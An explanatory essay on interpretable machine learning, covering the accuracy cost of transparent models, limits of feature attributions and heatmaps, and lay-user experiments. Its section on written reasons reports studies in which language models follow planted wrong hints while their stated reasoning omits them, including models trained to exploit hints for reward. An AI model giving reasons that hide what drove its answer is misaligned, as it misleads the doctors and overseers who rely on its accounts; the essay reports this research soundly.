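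## How much accuracy transparency costs

A hospital that replaces an opaque model with one its doctors can understand may have to accept more wrong predictions. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman, who developed the random forest, wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that this trade-off is largely a myth for high-stakes decisions based on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure).

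Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests that Breiman was thinking of linear models and trees grown by CART, his 1984 program. She also counts generalised additive models, points scores and carefully optimised trees as simple, as long as they fit on a sheet of paper. These can predict much better than a linear model because they are not limited to straight-line effects.

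CART chooses one test at a time and never changes it later, so it can miss a good tree. Suppose a machine has three switches, each independently on half the time, and breaks down whenever an odd number of them are on. Testing any one switch leaves a breakdown rate of 50% on both sides, so none of these tests helps by CART's criterion. But a tree with eight leaves that tests all three switches predicts every breakdown. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, and Rudin reports that they take only seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

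### Why many good models may include a simple one

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from an observation of Breiman's. Very different models often predict the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains all models whose loss is within a small margin of the best:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

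F is the class of models being considered, such as all trees with up to six levels. L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, for example the share of patients it misclassifies. f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin by which a model's loss may exceed that of f*. If the best model misclassifies 15% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 16%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

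*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, "under suitable assumptions", a simpler model with similar accuracy exists if the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, is large. The proof treats models as points in a space, where two models are close if they give similar predictions. The proof assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius δ, the complex model at the ball's centre has a simple model near it that is also in the set. If four separate balls fit into the set, it contains at least four simple models.

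Noise is supposed to make the set large. An outcome is noisy if patients with identical records can fare differently. Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise leads to simpler models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample of patients to another. On 1,000 patients, a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and one of 30% has a standard error of 1.4 points.
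2. Results on the training data therefore become a worse guide to results on new patients, and complex models do badly in validation.
3. The analyst responds by choosing a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In that class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one, because moving to a simpler class removes bad models much faster than good ones.

The argument about balls then suggests that an even simpler class may also contain a good model. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the researchers prove directly that adding noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio.

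The argument has several gaps. The ratio in the fourth step measures closeness only to the best model in the class the analyst has chosen. If the analyst has simplified too much, the ratio may be high only because most of the remaining models are equally mediocre. The assumption that every complex model has a simple neighbour can also fail. For example, no additive model comes close to the tree that predicts the machine's breakdowns. Even if a simple model is proved to exist, a hospital's software may be unable to find it. Somebody must also choose the margin θ, and a margin of one percentage point allows 100 more errors per 10,000 patients.

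Rudin accepts that the theory is weaker where there is little noise. A photograph of a chair, for example, has a clear correct label, and complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. In medical imaging, the amount of noise depends on what is being predicted. A scan may show almost beyond doubt that a bone is broken, but it cannot show for certain whether the patient will develop cancer within five years.

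*On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) also notes that models in the same Rashomon set, which are similarly accurate, can contradict each other. Two models that each misclassify 15% of patients could disagree on up to 30% of them. A hospital that switches to a readable model of the same accuracy may therefore get different predictions for many patients. Breiman argued that if several good models give different accounts of the data, reading one of them does not reveal how the outcomes came about.

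### Additive models against common alternatives

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 runs to find good settings for every model, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that a readable model does not always predict worse, though an opaque model can still be better on a particular data set. Five of the six researchers had reached the same conclusion in a smaller comparison of five additive and six traditional models, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, so the two studies are not independent.

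*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 data sets. The researchers who ran these tests preferred the neural network on 27% of the data sets and the additive model on 19%, and judged the two equal on 9%. For the rest, they stated no clear preference, often because they were promoting another model.

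The reviewers also compared the reported errors directly. For predictions of a quantity, they often used

log(error of the additive model / error of the network),

which is zero when the two are equally accurate and about 0.1 when the additive model's error is 10% larger. The values scattered widely around zero. Networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but this advantage shrank over the years.

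This result does not transfer well to modern deep learning, because most of the networks were tiny. Among the third of cases reported in enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters beyond its input layer, whereas ResNet-50 has 25 million weights. The typical data set had 1,400 cases and seven inputs, and only 25 of the 430 data sets came from health or biomedicine. The review also did not compare additive models with boosted trees, which are usually stronger competitors than neural networks on tabular data.

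Doohan and colleagues also found that, after they accounted for data set size, year and similar factors, between 76% and 97% of the remaining variation in results was between papers. Two data sets in the same paper therefore tended to favour the same kind of model, perhaps because the data were similar or because the researchers had tuned one model more carefully than the other. In clinical prediction, Christodoulou and colleagues similarly found that machine learning did not automatically improve on traditional methods, and that many studies validated their models poorly or did not report clearly how they had done it.

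Readable models also differ in performance and training time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of readable model on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. Models designed to be as short as possible took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". A hospital that wants a very short model may have to accept longer training as well as lower accuracy.

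*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose the most accuracy when an outcome depends on several inputs at once. The machine with three switches is an extreme case. When we know the positions of two switches, the chance of a breakdown is still 50%, so every curve and two-way table in an explainable boosting machine would be flat. The model would do no better than a coin toss, while the small tree makes no errors. Few real data sets are like this, but the example shows that a poor result for one kind of transparent model does not prove that an opaque model is necessary.

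### Explainable boosting machines in current rankings

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known current ranking of models for tabular data. Its creators examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. They tested 16 kinds of model, including the explainable boosting machine, and tried up to 200 random settings for most of them.

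TabArena uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one model beats another. If a model's rating is d points higher than its opponent's, its expected share of wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that reproduces the official ranking as of June 2026, gives these ratings for the best version of each model. The last column applies the formula to the explainable boosting machine:

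| Model | Elo rating | Share of comparisons the explainable boosting machine should win |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon (a combination of many models) | 1695 | 8% |
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 1673 | 9% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1513 | 20% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 28% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1375 | 36% |
| **Explainable boosting machine** | 1272 | |
| Random forest | 1171 | 64% |
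| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 86% |

The explainable boosting machine beats random forests, which Breiman thought had to be complex to be accurate. But it usually loses to tuned boosted trees and nearly always loses to the best foundation model. The maintainers have updated TabArena since June, so the exact ratings will have changed.

The ratings do not measure how much accuracy is lost. A model that was less accurate than its rival on every data set would lose every comparison, whether the gap was 0.1 percentage points or ten. The ranking is therefore compatible with Rudin's view that the differences are small, but it contradicts her stronger 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems because they can't.

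### Tabular foundation models

The models at the top of the ranking, called tabular foundation models, are recent. They are large neural networks that have learned from a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial, how inputs tend to relate to outcomes. For example, a hospital gives such a network the records and outcomes of past patients and a new patient's record, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome in one pass, without adjusting its weights. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, an article in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, dates the first model of this line, TabPFN, to 2022 and describes it as clunky and suitable only for small data sets. In the author's opinion, the second version made the approach a serious competitor in early 2025.

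These foundation models are even harder to interpret than an ordinary network. The hospital has no model of its own for an engineer to inspect, and the foundation model uses the records of all the other patients to calculate a prediction for one. If an explainable boosting machine gives a strange prediction, a doctor can look up the curve responsible, but with a foundation model the cause might be the weights, the hospital's records or how the two interact.

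Foundation models also rank high on TabBench V2, where they win about 83% of comparisons, according to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*. But TabBench, like TabArena, randomly splits each data set into training and test data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 data sets, some of which required harder tests. In a grouped test, for example, the test patients come from hospitals that do not appear in the training data. Foundation models did best on small data sets with random splits. They fell behind tuned trees and ordinary neural networks on grouped data and on data sets with more than 100,000 training rows. They also seemed to do worse in tests on later data, but the size of those data sets explained most of the difference.

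Some of the people who run these benchmarks also develop the leading models, and several work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. They disclose this, and their code is public. Their second benchmark shows weaknesses in their own product, which makes its results more credible.

### Images and text

For images, no fully readable model competes with deep networks, so the comparison is between ordinary networks and networks that are readable only in their last step. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that argues for transparent models, claims that many such networks, such as prototype and concept models, gain interpretability without losing accuracy.

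The original experiments support this only in part. On bird photographs, the prototype network ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers. Koh and colleagues' concept models predicted arthritis grades from knee X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of about 0.42 grades compared with 0.44. On bird images, they misclassified about 20%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

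The 20% error came from a model whose two parts were trained together, which allows information other than the named concepts to leak through the concept scores. When the researchers trained the parts separately, the error rose to about 24%, so making the prediction depend more strictly on the named concepts reduced accuracy. On the knee X-rays, separate training made little difference, perhaps because the ten concepts cover most of what determines the grade.

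Text has no widely used equivalent of these models, and Rudin counts language among the problems where complex networks dominate. But a large network is not always the best way to process text that is one column in a table. *Beyond IID* compared two ways of converting such columns into numbers, a large language model and a classical method based on word frequencies. The language model worked better for short texts, but word frequencies generally worked better for texts averaging more than 50 characters. The comparison kept only 32 numbers from the language model's description of each text, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Most of the prediction models that used these numbers were opaque, so the result is not evidence that a readable model can match a language model at understanding text.

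### What a gap means in missed cases

To judge whether a loss of accuracy matters, a hospital needs to know how many patients it affects. The consultancy AIMultiple reports scores instead of ranks. On its smallest data sets with purely numerical inputs, the best foundation model had an average AUC of 93.7%, compared with 91.2% for logistic regression. In diagnosis, the AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well a model's scores separate patients with the disease from those without it.

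Suppose that 5% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that a hospital sets each model's alarm threshold so that 10% of healthy patients trigger a false alarm. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the share of sick patients that a model finds is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The middle row shows an imagined readable model that is only half a percentage point behind the best:

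| Model | AUC | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 93.7% | 406 | 94 | 950 |
| Imagined readable model | 93.2% | 398 | 102 | 950 |
| Logistic regression | 91.2% | 368 | 132 | 950 |

Logistic regression misses almost 40 more cases than the foundation model, which is a serious loss if the disease is dangerous and treatable. The imagined model misses eight more than the foundation model. If only 0.5% of patients had the disease, logistic regression would miss about four more cases than the foundation model, and the imagined model about one more.

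The example only illustrates the scale of the problem, because the scores are averages over unrelated data sets, real patients' scores may not follow bell curves, and AIMultiple's comparison is less rigorous than TabArena's. Logistic regression is also the weakest transparent model in the ranking above, so an explainable boosting machine would probably lose less accuracy. But logistic regression dropped to 77.5% on AIMultiple's data sets that mix numbers with categories, so the simplest model may not be nearly as good for a hospital with such data.

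*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and choosing a complex one only if the gain is both statistically significant and relevant in practice. A gain of eight cases might not be statistically significant. If a model finds about 80% of 500 sick patients, the number it finds typically varies by about nine from one group of patients to the next by chance alone. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a small hospital may still be unable to tell which is better.

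### What accuracy benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks classify models as transparent by type, without checking whether people can read the top-scoring ones. TabArena chooses settings for accuracy, so an explainable boosting machine can use dozens of two-way tables. The version rated 1272 is also a weighted combination of several machines with different settings. Averaging their curves would keep it readable, but ensembles usually average predicted probabilities, which leaves no single set of curves that adds up exactly to the model's log-odds. A hospital that insists on one machine with 15 curves and no tables might get a less accurate model than the ranking suggests. Kruschel and colleagues examined how their additive models' graphs looked but did not test whether doctors could use them.

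A model that ranks high on a benchmark may also rank lower on different patients. Erickson and colleagues deliberately excluded data that change over time or between groups. *Beyond IID* includes such data. On two grouped data sets, replacing the grouped test with a random one changed the order of the models considerably, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. But its 11 models do not include the explainable boosting machine. A readable model could plausibly lose less accuracy at a new hospital, because its developers can remove patterns that are unlikely to hold there, but none of these benchmarks tests this.

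Benchmarks also keep the data fixed, so they don't measure any accuracy gained when people who can read a model find mistakes in the data. From 2007, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using reports typed by dispatchers and records of electrical equipment dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and define the problem better. Rudin says this improved accuracy overall, though she gives no figures.

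Correcting a model can lower its benchmark score. The pneumonia model, for example, treats asthma as a sign of low risk. If the hospital had always sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, the training and test records would both show few deaths among them. Deleting the asthma curve would then make the model look less accurate, even though relying on the original model could send asthma patients home when they needed intensive care.

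## Whether explanations report what the model did

A hospital that keeps an opaque model for its accuracy has to rely on separate explanations of the model's predictions. It is hard to check whether these explanations are faithful, because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. Some researchers have therefore proved limits on what an explanation method can reveal about any model. Others create test cases where they know part of the correct explanation, for example by planting a misleading cue in the training data.

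### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature attribution need not predict how the model's output would change if the feature changed. If a patient's oxygen level adds 10 points to the predicted risk, raising the oxygen value would not necessarily lower the prediction, though people often read attributions that way.

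Their proof covers every attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that has two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline. Second, if a model's prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, an input's attribution must depend only on its own curve.

Suppose a model predicts risk by adding up a separate curve for each input. Its oxygen curve is at 30 points for a patient with a saturation of 90% and averages 20 points over the baseline patients, so the attribution for oxygen is +10. The attribution depends only on the curve's height at 90% and its average, so it doesn't show whether a slightly higher saturation would raise or lower the predicted risk. Two curves that are identical between 85% and 95% can even give this patient attributions of +10 and −10 if they differ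 for baseline patients outside that range.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide which of two things a model does when one input changes slightly, such as whether its output rises or falls. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

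specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee more.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to respond differently in different parts of an input's range, as neural networks of reasonable size are. For a linear model, the attributions do reveal how the output responds. The input must also take more than a few values, and the baseline must include at least one patient whose value lies outside the range of interest. Because the theorem concerns only what attributions can guarantee, they may still be informative for the particular network a hospital has trained.

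Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image collections, with ten networks for each. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated every pixel as a separate input, whereas a radiologist looks at whole regions.

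They criticise a use of Shapley values in cancer research. Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results of clinical trials. But a rule can affect the results and still have a value near zero, because its effects in different situations can cancel out.

The reliable alternative is to run the model again with different inputs. To find out how predicted risk responds to oxygen, an engineer can enter 91%, 92% and 93% and compare the results. This takes few runs for one input, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels shifts the output by more than 1%. They assume that the output never changes faster than the inputs.

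### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a different argument against Shapley values. They call an input irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. Their main example is a small decision tree, retold here as a machine's warning light that comes on if a mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors has triggered. Suppose the switch is off and no sensor has triggered, so the light is off. The three sensor readings guarantee that the light stays off whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant.

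If all 16 combinations of switch and sensors are equally likely, the light is on in 3 of them, or 19%. The Shapley values must add up to the fall from 19% to 0. Each sensor gets −12 percentage points, and the irrelevant switch gets +17, the largest value. The switch gets this value because the formula also includes cases where the sensor readings are unknown. In those cases, learning that the switch is off doubles the chance that the light is on, from 3/16 to 3/8.

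The researchers then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one case. The share of individual cases was lower. The wrong ranking occurred in about 10% of roughly a million cases, and an irrelevant input outranked every other input, as the switch does, in 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such rankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also reports the problem in data sets, but on one artificial set the only irrelevant input scored below several relevant ones.

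Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. A defender can reply that this conclusion applies the wrong standard, because Shapley values divide up the gap between the average prediction and this one, and the switch does affect the average. An input that is irrelevant once the sensor readings are known may still matter to somebody who does not know them. The count also gives every function and every combination of inputs equal weight, although some functions are more common among real models and some combinations are more common among real patients. This defence justifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't help a mechanic who sees the switch at the top of a bar chart and inspects it first.

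### Scrambling a network's weights

The best-known test of heatmaps comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change. The researchers replaced the weights all at once, progressively layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A second test, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), trains a network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

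That review reports that maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a Grad-CAM heatmap. Their maps can look sharp and sensible because they trace edges in the picture, which are there regardless of what the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to changes in the weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps dropped close to zero once the last layer's weights were randomized.

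*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the verdict on guided backpropagation by showing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, even a random network's map may outline the object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The experiments put two objects, a shape and a digit, in each picture and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, where each map highlighted the object its network was trained to recognise and looked different from a random network's.

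Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map reports what the model did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network, found little similarity between the maps, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot show that, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

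### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know one cue the network uses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every training image of a car and to none of the cat images. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of a car. On images with the square, the brightest point fell on it 96% of the time for a plain gradient map and 100% of the time for a Grad-CAM heatmap. On images without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% of the time for Grad-CAM.

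This looks like success, but a heatmap might highlight a bright square even if the network ignored it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*. They had in mind a celebrated 2019 finding in which a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Researchers took this as proof that such maps expose shortcuts.

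Clark and colleagues put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it did not appear at all. The networks trained on the first set used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals.

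The researchers then measured the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area, divided by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, however the network had been trained. Even networks that had never seen a watermark produced maps that highlighted it. The table compares only the networks for which the watermark was a clue with those for which it was equally common on both animals:

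| Method | Variation in the ratio explained by the presence of a watermark | Variation explained by whether it was a clue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε version | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ version | 67% | 3% |

An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave similar results. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, the networks were about as accurate as before, but three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less importance instead of more.

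The study did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, and it ignored whether an attribution was positive or negative. The textbook's result also suggests that Grad-CAM can pick up a learned shortcut, since it highlighted the corner even in images with no watermark there. But Clark and colleagues show that a highlighted watermark gives an engineer reason to suspect the model relied on it, not proof that it did.

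A heatmap can also fail to reveal a shortcut. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) trained networks on pictures of pets whose backgrounds were correlated with the species. The heatmaps were concentrated on the animals although the networks depended strongly on the backgrounds, so an inspector who checked the heatmaps would have approved the networks.

Some shortcuts are hard to find because they are rare or have no visible location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises the usual practice of inspecting heatmaps one image at a time for cues that a human can see. If a network recognises the type of scanner from the texture of the whole image, there is no single spot to notice. The paper instead proposes an automatic comparison across a data set. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image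 Classification* (2025) adds up attributions by named parts of the image, and reports that this revealed shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. Both methods start from ordinary attributions, so bright or sharp-edged features could distort their results as well.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

In medicine, researchers often judge heatmaps by whether they mark the place a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods this way against radiologists on ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes, which is unsurprising given its coarse grid. It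 located findings better when the network was more confident, so its heatmaps are probably least accurate in the doubtful cases where a doctor most wants help.

These results matter to a doctor who wants a heatmap to point at the disease, but they do not measure faithfulness. A faithful heatmap scores badly if the network relied on something other than the disease, as with the boats recognised by the water around them.

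Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs in 100 X-rays. In 60 it relies on the edge of the lung, and in the other 40 on a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. A heatmap that showed exactly what the network relied on would match the radiologists' outlines in 60 cases. A method that ignored the network and always shaded the edge of the lung might match in 90. A hospital that chose the method with the better overlap would pick the second one, which would not show that the network relied on the drain.

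The same is true of written explanations. A doctor can judge whether one is medically plausible, but she cannot tell from her medical expertise whether the model used the reasons it gives.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who applies two attribution methods to the same prediction may get two different lists. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measures how much such lists differ. Suppose that the three most important inputs for a patient are these:

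| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen, raises risk | Oxygen, raises risk |
| 2 | Age, raises risk | Breathing rate, lowers risk |
| 3 | Breathing rate, raises risk | Blood pressure, lowers risk |

The lists share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 67%. Only oxygen has the same rank in both, so the rank agreement is 33%. Only oxygen has the same direction in both, so the sign agreement is also 33%. A paper that reported only feature agreement would not show that the methods give breathing rate opposite directions.

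Feature agreement also depends on the length of the lists. If a model has ten inputs and each method names five, two random lists will share half their features on average. If each method names all ten, agreement is always 100%.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they use different references and measure different things. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are right, either. In the watermark experiment, all five methods marked the watermark as important, even for networks trained without watermarked images.

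### Written reasons and planted hints

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered this text, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks.

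More recent tests ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic researchers published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that in this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such switches, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. After further training to exploit hints for a reward, models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

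Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the hinted option. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. It did in 70% of cases overall, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model made little difference, but the kind of hint made a large one:

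| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag beside the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint most relevant to a hospital. A doctor who types "I suspect pneumonia" may get back a diagnosis of pneumonia that gives anatomical reasons and doesn't mention her suggestion. She could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

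The percentages depend on how the researcher measures them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 75%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. A second judging procedure, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. These numbers are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a product's reasons are complete.

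A hospital whose software displays only the final answer would also miss most mentions of the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the private reasoning that precedes an answer referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the prompt contained a wrong hint, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in about half of the cases, but this did not make Claude more resistant to it.

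The researchers also had each model quote the passage of the question that supported each step of its reasoning. When they blanked out one passage at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases, which suggests that many of the stated steps were unnecessary. But if a patient has three clear signs of a disease, removing one should leave the diagnosis unchanged. The paper also reports that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, though for ChatGPT this comparison includes only eight wrong answers.

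*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 medical questions, correct answers often depended less on the clinical concepts the model cited than wrong answers did. Redundant evidence may also help explain this finding. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't take a correct answer as evidence that the model's stated reasons are faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint prompts a model to consider pneumonia, and the model then writes an argument for pneumonia that determines its answer. The text leaves out the hint but describes the rest of the process correctly. This is a fair objection to calling the text fabricated, but a doctor would still need to know about the hint in order to discount the answer.

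Written reasons can also fail when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models that reason at length before answering did better but still had the problem.

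### What a designer can conclude

The kind of explanation determines which claims a designer can make and which ones need a further test:

| Explanation | Reasonable conclusion | Claim that needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The explanation is the calculation, so it is faithful | That the pattern holds for other patients |
| Surrogate tree or rules | It predicts about as the original does, if someone has measured this | That the original uses the same inputs |
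| SHAP, integrated gradients | These numbers divide the gap between this prediction and the baseline | That changing an input would change the output |
| LIME, plain gradients | They may describe small changes to a record in a table | That they hold for larger changes or for images |
| Heatmap | This region is worth investigating | That the network relied on it, or ignored the rest |
| Counterfactual | This exact change alters the prediction, as one run can confirm | That a slightly larger change does too |
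| Prototypes, concepts | The last step of the calculation is as shown | That the scores mean what their labels suggest |
| Written reasons | A cue that they mention may have mattered | That a cue they omit did not matter |

For most entries in the last column, the test is to change the input and run the model again. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a chest drain can remove the drain from the image and see whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays this way with an image generator, which avoids the obvious traces of a crude edit. But the generator learned from X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs occur together, so when it removes the drain it may also make the lung look healthy. The engineer therefore has to check that nothing else in the image has changed.

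## Experiments with lay participants and what the pooled studies show

An accurate explanation of what a model did may not change people's decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers usually recruit people online and ask them to make a series of judgments, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Some participants see only the AI's prediction, and others also see an explanation.

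### The average gain from an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which every decision was either right or wrong. About 4,600 participants contributed to the comparison of explained advice with no advice, and about 7,700 to the comparison with prediction-only advice. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag expressed each gain in standard deviations:

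effect size = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of participants' accuracy.

To convert an effect size into percentage points, we need to know how much participants' accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 11.5 points in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people each judged the prices of 16 used cars. The last column of the table uses that figure:

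| Explained advice compared with | Effect size (95% interval) | Extra correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 6.0 |
| Prediction-only advice, all experiments | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 1.0 |
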